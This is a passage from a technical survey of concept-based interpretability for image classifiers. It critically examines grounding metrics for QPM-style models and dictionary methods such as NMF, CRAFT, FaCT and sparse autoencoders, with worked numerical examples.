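τ = 1 − average over features of ( max over classes of φ_cd )

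Suppose a feature's activation is split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four classes. The largest share is 0.4, so the feature's class-independence is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Only the largest share matters, so a feature with shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent would also have a class-independence of 0.6. *DINO-QPM* still defines the measure this way.

This metric does show that features tend to concentrate on one species in PIP-Net, a model that classifies by comparing patches of a photo with learned prototypes. PIP-Net's score of 75.6 percent means that the top species receives 24.4 percent of a feature's activation on average, whereas an even split over 200 species would give each 0.5 percent. Some of its features had 99 percent of their activation on one class. In QPM, the top species receives only 3 percent on average.

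But the dense network has the highest score in the table, 98.0, even though its features are the ones the method is meant to make more readable. The formula allows this because a feature that responded equally to every photo would detect nothing, yet on CUB it would score 1 − 1/200, or 99.5 percent. A perfect shared feature, fully active for its 20 species and never for the others, would score 1 − 1/20, or 95 percent. Norrenbrock and colleagues give this ideal as 90 percent in the CHiQPM paper because they subtract 20/200, but their formula subtracts only the share of a single class. Their conclusion that a model at about 95 percent is as good as perfect on this measure still holds. CHiQPM's 94.1 is therefore no worse than QPM's 97.0, and a score above 95 may only mean that the features also respond weakly to many other birds.

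Such weak responses can also hide a class detector. Suppose a feature averages 1 on cardinals and 0.2 on each of the other 199 species. Cardinals then receive 1/40.8 of the activation, so the feature scores 97.5 percent, more than QPM's average, although it is five times as active for cardinals as for any other species. On ImageNet, the newer, more class-specific PyTorch weights still scored 92.6 percent, compared with 99.4 percent for the older weights. A high class-independence score therefore rules out detectors that stay near their minimum on all other classes, like PIP-Net's, but not every class detector. It also doesn't measure whether the classes that share a feature have anything in common. A feature that responds to the necks of ten species and the tails of ten others would still reach 95 percent.

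### Contrastiveness

People usually describe a bird as having a red eye or not having one, so a feature with two clearly separate levels is easier to put into words than one that varies smoothly. To measure this, Norrenbrock and colleagues take a feature's values on all photos and fit two bell curves to them, one for the lower values and one for the higher. They then compute the area that the two curves share:

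contrastiveness = average over features of ( 1 − overlap of the two curves )

If the two curves are equally wide and their centres are two standard deviations apart, the overlap is 32 percent and the contrastiveness is 68. At four standard deviations, the contrastiveness is 95. So the dense network's contrastiveness of 74.4 corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations, and QPM's 96.0 to slightly more than four.

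PIP-Net reaches 99.5 on this measure with features that mostly detect single species. A cardinal detector, for example, scores well because its output has two perfectly separate levels, high for cardinals and zero for everything else. An ordinary dense Swin Transformer, with no selection or retraining of features, also scored 98.3 on CUB, and QPM built on the same network scored 98.5. The large gain with ResNet-50 may therefore be due as much to ResNet-50 as to QPM.

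CHiQPM's near-perfect contrastiveness score also comes partly from setting negative feature values to zero, which turns the lower bell curve into a narrow spike that hardly overlaps with the upper one. With neither this step nor the Feature Grounding Loss, contrastiveness was 97.1.

In an earlier analysis of Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on each feature's values and, where it found exactly two groups, counted the photos in the higher group. In the dense ResNet-50, about 15 percent of the features on CUB had two groups. Across five runs, only one of those features had a higher group with more photos than the largest class, so the team concluded that the dense network's two-group features were class detectors. In Q-SENN, most features had two groups, and the higher group was always larger than any one class. This test gives better evidence of sharing than contrastiveness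 alone, because it combines a clear split with a count of the photos in the higher group.

The measure can also give a low score to a feature that tracks a property people recognise. For example, a feature that faithfully tracked the length of a beak or the size of a bird would have low contrastiveness, because these properties come in degrees.

### Attribute alignment

The three scores so far don't involve any human concept. Attribute alignment does, because it compares the features with the 312 attributes that people annotated in CUB. For a feature and an attribute, Norrenbrock and colleagues take the feature's average on photos with the attribute and subtract its average on photos without it. They keep the attribute with the largest difference and divide by the feature's overall average above its minimum:

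r = average over features of ( max over attributes of (mean with − mean without) / (overall mean − minimum) )

Suppose a feature has a minimum of zero and an overall mean of 0.5. If it averages 2.0 on photos of birds with a red eye and 0.3 on the rest, its alignment with "red eye" is 1.7/0.5, or 3.4. In the table, the dense network has an average alignment of 1.0 and CHiQPM has one of 3.8.

These alignment scores can't distinguish a feature that detects "red eye" from one that detects only "bronzed cowbird". Suppose an attribute appears on every photo of 20 of the 200 species and on no others. A feature with the value 1 on exactly those photos has an overall mean of 0.1, so its alignment is 1/0.1, or 10. A detector for just one of the 20 species averages 1/20 on photos with the attribute, 0 on photos without it, and 1/200 overall, so its alignment is 0.05/0.005, which is also 10. The score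 is high whenever a feature stays off in the absence of the attribute, even if it also stays off for most birds that have it. The score is also higher for rare attributes, since a perfect detector of something visible in half of all photos would only reach 2.

A comparison with a concept bottleneck model also suggests caution about the alignment score. CHiQPM scored 3.8 without training on the attribute labels, while the bottleneck model, which learns to predict annotated attributes before it classifies, scored 3.0. The training conditions differed, but it would be odd to conclude that CHiQPM's features match the attributes better than features trained to predict them.

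In the team's ablations, removing Q-SENN's quantization, the rounding of its weights, raised alignment from 2.2 to 3.1 but also raised dependence from 30.0 to 46.8 percent. Removing the repeated assignment instead lowered alignment to 1.7 and hardly changed dependence, at 29.2 percent. The team concludes that repetition makes the features match human attributes better and quantization makes them less specific to a class.

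The evidence for the first conclusion is reasonable. The second is less secure, because unequal weights raise dependence by themselves. The feature with the largest weight tends to supply the largest share of the score, however general it is. Class-independence doesn't confirm the benefit either, since it is slightly higher for the SLDD-Model, which has unrounded weights, than for Q-SENN. The ablation does show that the two scores, which the team introduced together as measures of grounding, can move in opposite directions when a single part of the model changes.

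For CHiQPM, Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the Feature Grounding Loss, the training term that pushes up all of the true class's features equally. They compared it with two ordinary penalties on activation, one for all features and one only for features that don't belong to the true class:

| CHiQPM on CUB | Attribute alignment | Share of features active on a test photo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the loss | 3.0 | 39.9 |
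| Penalty on all features instead | 3.4 | 31.3 |
| Penalty on features of other classes instead | 3.6 | 26.4 |
| With the loss | 3.8 | 22.3 |

Alignment rises steadily as fewer features are active. The team suggests this is because the concept shared by a feature's classes becomes less abstract. Another explanation is that removing weak, scattered responses lowers the overall mean, which is the denominator of r, and so raises the score even if the feature's strongest responses stay the same. The two explanations are compatible, since a feature that no longer responds to irrelevant things is a cleaner detector, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes. More than half of CHiQPM's lead over QPM comes from zeroing negative values rather than from the loss or the penalties. Without the loss or the zeroing, alignment was 1.9, the same as QPM's, and zeroing alone raised it to 3.0.

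### Structural grounding

Rather than examine single features, structural grounding compares classes. The idea is that two species that look alike to people should also have similar lists of features in the model. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe each species by 312 numbers, the fractions of its photos on which annotators saw each attribute, and compute the cosine similarity between every two species. They select the 25 most similar pairs and compare these similarities with the ones between the same species' rows of weights in the last layer:

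structural grounding = (sum of the model's similarities) / (sum of the annotated similarities)

In QPM, two species that share k of their five features have a similarity of k/5. The shiny and bronzed cowbirds share four, so their similarity is 0.8, while their annotated similarity is 0.97. If all 25 pairs had these similarities, the score would be 0.8/0.97, or 82 percent. This is roughly the maximum for a model with five features per class, because no two classes may share all five. If the solver assigned features at random, two species would share half a feature on average, and the score would be about 10 percent. QPM's score of 47.9 percent is far above that, and CHiQPM's score of 75.0 percent is close to the maximum.

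However, the formula contains only the last layer's weights, not the features. This is why the sparse layer without retraining scores 2.5 and the dense network scores 34.0, even though their features are identical. In QPM and CHiQPM, the solver fixes the assignment matrix before retraining, so later changes to the features cannot affect the score.

Practically all of CHiQPM's 27-point gain therefore comes from its new constraint. The Feature Grounding Loss and the zeroing of negative values only affect the later training. The constraint requires 100 pairs of species to share exactly four features, while the score is computed on 25 pairs, so a high score was likely as long as the constraint was applied to the right pairs.

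This is a real finding, though a smaller one than the jump from 47.9 to 75.0 suggests. The solver chose the pairs from the correlations between the dense network's features and the class labels, without any attribute annotations, so many of the species that the network treats as similar must also look similar to people. The gain also appeared with other networks: from 39.0 to 68.5 with ResNet-34, from 34.8 to 52.8 with Inception V3, and from 45.1 to 65.4 with a small Swin Transformer. But these results concern only which species share features, and they leave open what the shared features respond to.

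The score has two further weaknesses. It doesn't fall when a model gives similar lists to species that look different, because the formula leaves those pairs out. It also rises when a model makes two classes almost identical, even though an explanation should tell them apart. The second weakness affected a version of the score for ImageNet. ImageNet has no attribute annotations, so the team estimated the similarity of classes from their names with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The SLDD-Model scored highest, with 36.9 to QPM's 34.5, partly because it made some pairs of classes nearly identical. The name similarities were also poor. "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" ranked 828th in similarity among all pairs, below "hog" and "tank" and "hamster" and "snail".

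### Why the QPM team did not score each feature's meaning

The QPM paper does not include the obvious measure of how well each feature matches a single human concept. Norrenbrock and colleagues point to polysemantic features and argue that measuring this properly would take a dataset labelled with every concept a network might learn. In the CHiQPM paper they measure attribute alignment again, but they write that proper metrics for polysemanticity are missing and leave studies with human participants to future work.

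In an appendix, the QPM team explains why training would leave some features with several meanings. An extra meaning does harm only if it raises a class score that is already high. Suppose the bronzed cowbird's red-eye feature also responds to something on gulls. On a photo of a gull, the cowbird's other four features are low, so the extra activation doesn't change the result. If the feature responded to something on shiny cowbirds, it would cause errors, because those birds share the other four features. Training therefore strongly discourages extra meanings among similar species but only weakly elsewhere. This would account for the team's observation that the link to red eyes weakened as they added less similar birds. An average like r is limited because it mixes comparisons where the feature has a single meaning with comparisons where it doesn't.

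Another appendix examines errors. The ImageNet model classified 87 percent of the Rottweiler and Doberman photos correctly. The team shows errors on photos where the head is hidden, where little but the head is visible, and where the head is in an awkward pose. One supposed error looks like a wrong label. The photo was labelled "Rottweiler", but the model classified it as a Greater Swiss mountain dog. The mountain dog's features responded in the expected places, while most of the Rottweiler's features barely responded. On CUB, the model could confuse the two cowbirds when the red eye wasn't visible.

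These cases are better evidence of what a feature means than most of the scores, because a wrong name would have led to wrong expectations. If the "head" feature responded to the chest, hiding the head should not matter. But the team selected the photos and didn't count how many of all the errors fit the explanation. A hidden head also makes the breeds harder for any classifier to distinguish, so some of these errors would occur whatever the feature detects.

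### What the scores say about the three claims

The five scores mostly give indirect evidence about the first of the three claims in an explanation by concepts, that the names are right. Class-independence and contrastiveness can count against a name, for example when a supposed "red eye" feature has nearly all of its activation on one species, but both scores would be the same whatever the feature was named. Only alignment compares features with possible names, and it can't distinguish a feature that detects an attribute from one that detects a single species with that attribute.

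Dependence concerns the second claim, that the network uses the features, because it describes how the score is divided among them. It adds little for these models because the last layer already shows what each feature contributes. Structural grounding tests whether the assignment matrix groups species as people would, which is separate from the three claims. None of these measures tests the third claim, that the list is complete.

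## Extracting shared concepts and computing their exact contributions

QPM and its relatives have shared features because their developers retrained a network to produce them. To explain a network without retraining it, researchers have to find features in the activations it already computes. They usually collect activations from many images, without concept labels, and search for a set of feature vectors, called a dictionary, whose weighted sums reproduce those activations. To interpret a vector in the dictionary, they look at the images where its weight is largest.

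The earlier methods usually build a separate dictionary for each class, whereas sparse autoencoders build one for all classes, so we can see directly when two classes use the same feature.

### Non-negative factorisation: ICE and CRAFT

Let A be a table of activations with one row per image and one column per neuron. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that have no negative entries and minimise

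½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

This is half the sum of the squared differences between A and its reconstruction UWᵀ. Each column of W is a feature vector, and each row of U lists how much of each feature vector an image contains. Since no entry is negative, the feature vectors cannot cancel each other out.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, applied NMF to the last grid of activations in a convolutional network, using only images of one class. Their method, ICE, treats each grid position as its own row. Only pooling and a linear layer follow this grid, so every concept has a fixed weight for the class, which is the dot product of its feature vector and the class weights. Whatever NMF fails to reproduce adds a leftover term:

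logit = Σ (amount × concept weight) + leftover + bias

Suppose the feature vectors are p₁ = (1, 1, 0) and p₂ = (0, 1, 1), the class weights are (1, 0.5, 2), and the bias is zero. An image has the activation vector (2.2, 2.8, 1.2). The closest combination is 2p₁ + p₂ = (2, 3, 1), which leaves a remainder of (0.2, −0.2, 0.2). The concept weights are 1.5 and 2.5, so the concepts contribute 3 and 2.5 to the logit, and the remainder contributes 0.5. These add up to the logit of 6.

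Zhang and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 5 to 50 feature vectors to each class of ImageNet and CUB. Principal component analysis (PCA) preserved the class scores best, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) came close, and k-means clustering did worst. NMF gave the most interpretable results in an experiment where people matched and described highlighted concepts. The team also suggested avoiding approximation altogether by discarding the original last layers and classifying with the reconstruction. With 30 or more concepts per class, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percent, although there were only five candidate classes.

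*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) runs NMF on crops of images, so that each row covers only part of a scene. It uses images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network, not the labels. In the main example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photo of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced this to a "dirt" concept and a "ski pants" concept, the latter from photos of people clearing snow.

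Layers near the output tend to merge the different concepts of a class because they are trained to represent images of the same class similarly. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops that contain the most of it and runs NMF on them again at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. To check whether this helps, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept. Non-experts found the odd one out 61 percent of the time for the original concepts and 67 percent for the sub-concepts. Machine-learning experts improved from 70 to 75 percent, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

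CRAFT ranks concepts by their total Sobol index. It multiplies each concept's amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much the output Y varies:

Sᵢ = (average variance of Y when only concept i's multiplier changes) / (total variance of Y)

This works for any later layers, but the index measures variance rather than a share of the logit. With a linear last layer, variance grows with the square of the contribution. Two concepts that contribute 4 and 1 points therefore have indices of 16/17 and 1/17, or 94 and 6 percent, although their shares of the sum are 80 and 20 percent. A concept that lowers the logit by 4 points also gets the same index as one that raises it by 4.

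### Subspaces with an exact sum: MCD

In MCD, whose concepts can be subspaces of several dimensions, Vielhaben and colleagues express each activation from a grid position as a combination of as few others as possible and then group those that depend on one another. PCA finds the main directions in each group, and these span the concept. The directions perpendicular to all the concepts form a leftover subspace. Every activation vector φ then splits into exactly one part per subspace, and the dot product of each part with the class weights w is that concept's relevance:

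φ·w = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_leftover

The left side is the logit without its bias. For a photo of a police van, the concepts looked like windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building, and tyres. All five raised the logit, while the leftover, mostly background, lowered it.

Vielhaben and colleagues also define a completeness score:

η = 1 − |w_leftover|² / |w|²

This is the fraction of the squared length of the class weights that lies within the concepts. In the small example above, it is 60 percent. For the police van, the team chose enough concepts to reach 50 percent. Because the score uses only the weights, it measures how much the concepts could contribute to the class in general, not how much of one photo's logit they explain.

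The team argues that the exact sum ties the concepts to the model's actual reasoning, but many other sets of concepts would also account for the whole logit. In the small example, suppose we replace p₂ with p₁ + p₂ = (1, 2, 1). The reconstruction (2, 3, 1) is now one unit of p₁ plus one unit of the new vector. The contributions change from 3 and 2.5 to 1.5 and 4, which still add up to 5.5, but p₁ is now the less important concept instead of the more important one. An exact sum therefore cannot show which directions the network treats as separate features.

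### Matching the predictions as well: FACE

A small reconstruction error can also accompany a large error in the logit. Suppose the activations and feature vectors stay the same, but the class weights change to (11, −9.5, 12). The concept weights are still 1.5 and 2.5, so the concepts still contribute 5.5 points, but the logit is now 12 and the small leftover supplies the other 6.5. NMF would return the same dictionary in both cases because it doesn't use the class weights. MCD's completeness score would reveal the problem by falling from 60 percent to about 1 percent.

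Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, address this by adding a second term to the NMF objective:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

p lists the network's class probabilities for the original activations, and q lists those for their reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. λ sets how much matching the class probabilities matters compared with reproducing the activations.

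The test used only images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. The network recognised only 40 percent of the "train" images after reconstruction with CRAFT, while FACE preserved the correct label in every class. Across the ten ImageNet classes tested, FACE's average divergence was 0.22, only slightly better than CRAFT's 0.24, and ICE's was 0.36. The gap between FACE and CRAFT was wider with MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where FACE also scored 0.22 and CRAFT scored 0.40.

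Bhusal and colleagues justify the method with a known inequality, which limits the sum of the absolute differences between p and q to √(2·KL). For a divergence of 0.22, this limit is about 0.66. Moving probability from one class to another counts twice in the sum, so up to a third of the probability could move to other classes. The guarantee by itself is therefore fairly weak, though the actual differences may be much smaller.

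For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. The team concludes that the network relies on facial features, which may be right, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The two dictionaries in the example with p₁ + p₂ rank the concepts differently, yet they produce the same reconstruction and so the same divergence, which means FACE's extra term can't be used to choose between them. FACE also works only on convolutional networks, and the team did not test whether people understand its concepts.

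### What a separate dictionary for each class cannot show

Like ICE and CRAFT, FACE analyzes one class at a time. If a network uses the same wheel feature for school buses and tractors, these methods return a separate vector for it in each class's dictionary, without linking the two. Comparing the vectors afterwards may not help much, because each dictionary can mix the wheel feature with other features.

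Such mixing is likely when two properties always appear together within a class. Suppose every school bus photo contains wheels and yellow paint in the same proportion. A single "yellow with wheels" vector then reproduces the activations perfectly, so splitting it would not improve NMF's fit. Photos that show one property without the other, such as photos of green tractors, could help NMF separate them, but a dictionary for school buses is computed without such photos.

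NMF and MCD can mathematically use one dictionary for all classes, and Vielhaben and colleagues let users choose images from all classes. But 25 feature vectors, the number Bhusal and colleagues used for each class, are too few to cover 1,000 classes in much detail. A shared dictionary has to be much larger, and the method has to handle many more activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary as a small neural network. For an activation vector a, it computes

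u = TopK(ReLU(Ea + b))

â = Du

The encoder E and the bias b turn the activations a into a list of amounts u, one for each feature vector in the dictionary. These vectors are the columns of D. ReLU sets negative amounts to zero, and TopK, in the variant shown here, keeps only the K largest. Training adjusts E, b and D so that the reconstruction â is close to a across images of all classes.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point out that this is the same problem that the older methods solve. All of them minimise the squared difference between the activations and a sum of feature vectors, but under different restrictions:

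| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each activation vector uses exactly one feature vector |
| PCA | The feature vectors are perpendicular |
| NMF | All amounts and feature vectors are non-negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the amounts, and few of them are non-zero |

Sparse autoencoders have the practical advantage of training in small batches, like any other neural network. They also reproduce activations better than NMF. On DINOv2, with 2,000 feature vectors, a TopK autoencoder captured about 90 percent of the variance, while two variants of NMF captured 67 and 55 percent.

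With one dictionary, it is easy to measure how widely classes share an entry. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, use entropy for this. They take each class's share of an entry's total activation, as in the class-independence score, and compute

H = −Σ (share × log share)

An entry that responds to a single class has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to all 1,000 ImageNet classes has an entropy of about 6.9. Unlike class-independence, entropy distinguishes shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent (1.28) from shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent (1.33). The entries the team found ranged from a fox head shared by two classes to animal eyes shared by many species.

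Attaching a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary network doesn't make the explanation exact. The reconstruction misses part of the activations, and if other layers follow, no fixed weight connects each entry to the logit.

### B-cos layers

FaCT solves both problems by changing the network. It uses a type of layer that *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced to make networks easier to explain.

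An ordinary neuron computes the dot product of its weights w and its input x, which equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(angle between them). A B-cos neuron scales its weights to length one and raises the cosine to a power B:

output = ‖x‖ · |cos|ᴮ · sign(cos)

Take B = 2 and x = (3, 4), which has length 5. If w = (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, compared with 3 for an ordinary neuron. If w = (0.6, 0.8), w points in the same direction as x and the output is 5, the largest possible value. Training can therefore only produce large outputs by aligning the weights with patterns in the input, which makes the weights easier to recognise when displayed as an image.

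The same output equals |cos|ᴮ⁻¹ times the ordinary dot product. For this particular x, the neuron with weights (1, 0) behaves exactly like a linear neuron with weights (0.6, 0). A different x would change the factor 0.6. A whole layer is therefore a matrix whose entries depend on the input, and a stack of layers multiplies out to a single matrix:

f(x) = M(x) x

An ordinary ReLU network also reduces to a linear function for each input, plus constants from the biases. Böhle and colleagues note that people usually can't make sense of that function's weights.

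### FaCT: concepts inside the forward pass

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. They kept the networks' weights fixed and inserted a sparse autoencoder after one layer. The remaining layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction â, so no information can bypass its dictionary. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 entries, of which usually 16 or 32 are active at each grid position. They call every entry a concept, whether or not people can recognise what it detects.

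The autoencoder has no biases. For a given image, the layers after it act as a linear function of â, with a list of weights m for each class. The derivation takes two substitutions:

logit = m · â = m · (Du) = Σ cₖuₖ

Here uₖ is the activation of concept k, and cₖ is the dot product of m with the concept's feature vector. Each term cₖuₖ is concept k's total contribution to the logit across all grid positions.

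The same reasoning works backwards to the pixels. The layers before the autoencoder multiply the image x by a matrix N(x), and the encoder multiplies the result by E. ReLU and TopK then multiply each entry by one if they keep it and by zero if they don't. Writing R for this last step, we get

u = R E N(x) x

so each concept's activation is a sum of pixel contributions. A bias anywhere in this chain would add an amount that belongs to no concept or no pixel. The team can also insert autoencoders at two layers and express late concepts in terms of early ones. In their school bus example, an early "yellow" concept supplied 4.3 percent of the logit, and an early "curve" concept supplied 2.9 percent of the later "wheel" concept.

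These sums are exact, but they don't predict how the logit would change if a concept were deleted. Suppose two concepts have activations of 2 and 1 and input-dependent weights of 1.5 and −0.5, so the logit is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Deleting the first concept would lower the logit by 3, to −0.5, if the weights stayed fixed. But the weights depend on the activations, so they change too, and the logit may fall by a different amount.

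A single B-cos neuron with B = 2 behaves this way if its weights point in the direction (3, −1) and a later step multiplies its output by √5. For the activations (2, 1), the effective weights are 1.5 and −0.5. Deleting the first concept changes the activations to (0, 1), and the second concept's weight shrinks to about −0.22. The logit falls to −0.22, a drop of 2.72. In a deep network, the weights could change much more, and deleting a concept with a positive contribution could even raise the logit.

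Other sets of contributions can also add up to the same output. For the same neuron, the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change in each activation, is 2 for the first concept and −1.5 for the second. Multiplying these by the activations gives 4 and −1.5, which also add up to 2.5. FaCT's weights are the ones the network applies to this image, while the gradient also includes how those weights change with the activations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore needed a separate deletion test to measure how well their contributions rank the concepts by effect.

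### What FaCT costs and what it explains

Inserting the autoencoder into a B-cos network lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. This figure doesn't include any accuracy difference between B-cos and ordinary networks. The autoencoder also added little computing time. DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without it and at most 112 with it.

The explanation is exact for this modified network, so someone who deploys FaCT gets an exact account of the deployed model. It isn't exact for the original B-cos network, which uses the full activations instead of their reconstruction. It also doesn't explain an ordinary ResNet-50, which has different layers and weights.

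Removing the biases also caused a few concepts in the early layers to be active on every image and contribute to every decision. The team suspects that these concepts represent the average activation, which an ordinary autoencoder could store in its biases. Their contributions are as exact as those of other concepts, but they explain little about why the network predicted one class over another.

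The shared dictionary is most useful for explaining errors. In one case, FaCT classified a photo of basketball players as volleyball. Some concepts were among the 12 largest contributors to both the "basketball" and "volleyball" logits, and these looked like balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts, and limbs. The paper also shows one concept that contributed only to "volleyball" and one that contributed only to "basketball". CRAFT, applied to the same photo with an ordinary ResNet-50, produced a separate list of concepts for each class. Both lists contained something like a floor, but CRAFT gave no indication that the two were related.

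In FaCT, the weights differ between classes, so the shared "ball" concept could add more to volleyball than to basketball and be part of the reason for the error. In QPM, a shared feature adds the same amount to both logits and cancels, so it would be valid to conclude that the shared concepts caused the confusion and the other two should have prevented it. FaCT reports contributions as percentages of each logit's own positive total, and these can't be subtracted from each other. Explaining why volleyball won would require the difference in points for each concept.

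### The C²-score

To measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compare the highlighted regions with the help of DINOv2. For each image I, they average DINOv2's features over the picture, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more to the concept. This gives a list of numbers e_I that describes what the concept responded to. They then compare all pairs of different images:

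consistency = Σ s_I s_J cos(e_I, e_J)

The weight s_I is the image's share of the concept's total activation. The C²-score subtracts the consistency of a random concept, which highlights random regions:

C² = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a random concept

The subtraction matters because images of the same class look similar under almost any concept. A random concept scores 0.0005 on images from all of ImageNet but about 0.40 on images from a single class. Without the subtraction, a method that uses one dictionary per class would appear consistent even if its concepts were meaningless.

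On the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 and the B-cos network's channels scored 0.09. Both respond to images from all classes, so they have the same baseline. FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT, but that comparison is less fair because each CRAFT concept comes from a single class. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so after subtracting the baseline, a perfect single-class concept can score at most about 0.60, while a perfect shared concept can score close to 1.

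The score depends on which images DINOv2 represents as similar. It also covers only the 5 percent of images that activate a concept most, with a minimum of ten if the concept has that many, so it leaves out lower activations, as a gallery of top images does.

In a user study, 38 volunteers also rated how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that activated each concept most. They saw 100 early and 100 late concepts from FaCT's DenseNet-121, and 30 channels from each depth for comparison, divided among ten groups. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the channels at both depths. Their ratings also agreed with the C²-score. For 33 of the 38 volunteers, the ranking of late concepts had a correlation above 0.4 with the ranking by C²-score.

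Half of the FaCT pictures highlighted the pixels behind the concept, and the other half showed the plain images. Highlighting raised the ratings of early concepts by about half a point on average. The team's examples of this are concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. With about four people rating each version, some of those low ratings were probably due to chance and would have risen anyway. The study also measured only whether a concept felt clear to people, so two people could both rate it 5 while having different ideas of what it detects. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that some of FaCT's concepts were hard to interpret even though their contributions were exact.

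### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If a dictionary describes features that the network really has, training it again should give roughly the same result. Fel and colleagues tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the same activations with different random starts. They paired each feature vector in one dictionary with one in the other so as to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

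stability = highest possible average of cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ) over all ways of pairing the entries

Identical dictionaries score 1, but the TopK autoencoder scored only 0.54 on DINOv2. In one example, the closest match in another run to the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58. The team describes a score around 0.5 as roughly half of the concepts surviving and the rest being new. It could also mean that every entry has a partner at an angle of about 60 degrees. The score is an average, so it can't distinguish these cases, but in both an explanation would depend on the random start.

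Their remedy is the archetypal autoencoder, which requires each feature vector to be a weighted average of real activations. Since there are too many activations to average over, they first summarise them by 32,000 cluster centres, C:

D = WC + Λ

The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to one. The small correction Λ lets the feature vectors move slightly away from the averages. With this correction, stability on DINOv2 rose to 0.93, while the share of variance captured stayed at 89 percent. NMF variants were equally stable but captured much less of the variance.

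Part of this gain may come from a common starting point. In the team's code outline, W begins as an identity matrix, so each feature vector starts at a cluster centre, and two runs that use the same centres would begin with the same dictionary. Stability also doesn't show that the features are right, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would have a stability score of 1.

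Fel and colleagues therefore ran two other tests. In one, they made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20 and checked whether each object had an entry that was high only when that object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal version reached 94 percent accuracy and the TopK autoencoder reached 81 percent. The 81 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because most objects are absent from any given collage. With 20 possible objects, each is absent from 80 percent of the collages, so an entry that never responds would be right 80 percent of the time. With nine objects, it would be right 56 percent of the time.

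The other test measured how closely the dictionary's best-matching entry aligned with each class's weights in the last layer. With the largest dictionary on ResNet-50, the archetypal version scored 0.62 and the TopK autoencoder 0.31. This shows that the entries point in directions that affect the output. However, the test favors class-specific entries over shared concepts, since a dictionary with one detector per class could score a perfect 1.

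FaCT uses ordinary TopK autoencoders. Between dictionaries trained with different values of K on DenseNet-121, stability was 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at the last one. Both scores are higher than the 0.54 on DINOv2, but the network, the layers and the type of comparison all differ. At this level of stability, two equally exact FaCT explanations of the same photo could still list partly different concepts.

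### One dictionary for several networks

If several networks trained in different ways rely on the same feature, that would be a reason to think it reflects something in the images rather than an accident of one training run. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on three networks: a vision transformer (ViT), DINOv2, and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text. Earlier cross-model methods gave each network its own feature vectors and aligned only the numbering, so that entry 12 meant the same thing in every network. Zhu and Luo wanted the networks to share the vectors too.

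Because the networks' activation vectors have different lengths, a fixed random projection first converts them to the same length. One encoder then computes amounts z for all three networks. A learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, divides every amount between a shared dictionary and a private one:

activations of network i ≈ (g × z) D_shared + ((1 − g) × z) D_private,i

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction by the two dictionaries together and by the shared one alone. It also rewards similar shared amounts when different networks process the same image. The shared dictionary captured about 54 percent of the variance, both dictionaries together captured 60 percent, and a separate autoencoder for each network captured 71 percent.

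Zhu and Luo trained a linear classifier on each network's projected activations to see which concepts matter for classification. They then applied each classifier to the reconstruction and ranked the concepts in each image by their contribution to the correct class. When they kept only the ten highest-ranked shared concepts, the predicted class matched the prediction from the full dictionary in 62 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the network. Agreement fell to between 26 and 48 percent when they removed only those ten.

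A short list of concepts thus contains much of the evidence that this classifier uses. But the ten concepts can be different for every image, and the baseline predictions come from the reconstruction, which misses 40 percent of the variance. The predictions also come from the added classifier, not from the networks' own outputs, so the result doesn't show that ViT or SigLIP uses these concepts in its own decisions. Predictions stayed the same in at least a quarter of cases after the removal, so the other concepts often contain enough evidence for the same answer.

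The shared amounts carry information across networks. Zhu and Luo took the reconstruction of an image from one network and searched for the same image among 50,000 reconstructions from another. Searches using the shared part succeeded up to about a hundred times as often as those using the private part or the projected activations, which did little better than chance, but the success rates were still low. After they trained a linear layer to translate activations from CLIP, which wasn't among the training networks, the dictionary also captured about half of the variance in CLIP.

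These results show that the networks can be described in common terms, but not that they learned the same features independently. Training explicitly pushed the shared amounts to agree, and the split between shared and private entries depends on a setting that Zhu and Luo had to tune by trial and error.

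## Training features to match named concepts, and what else they carry

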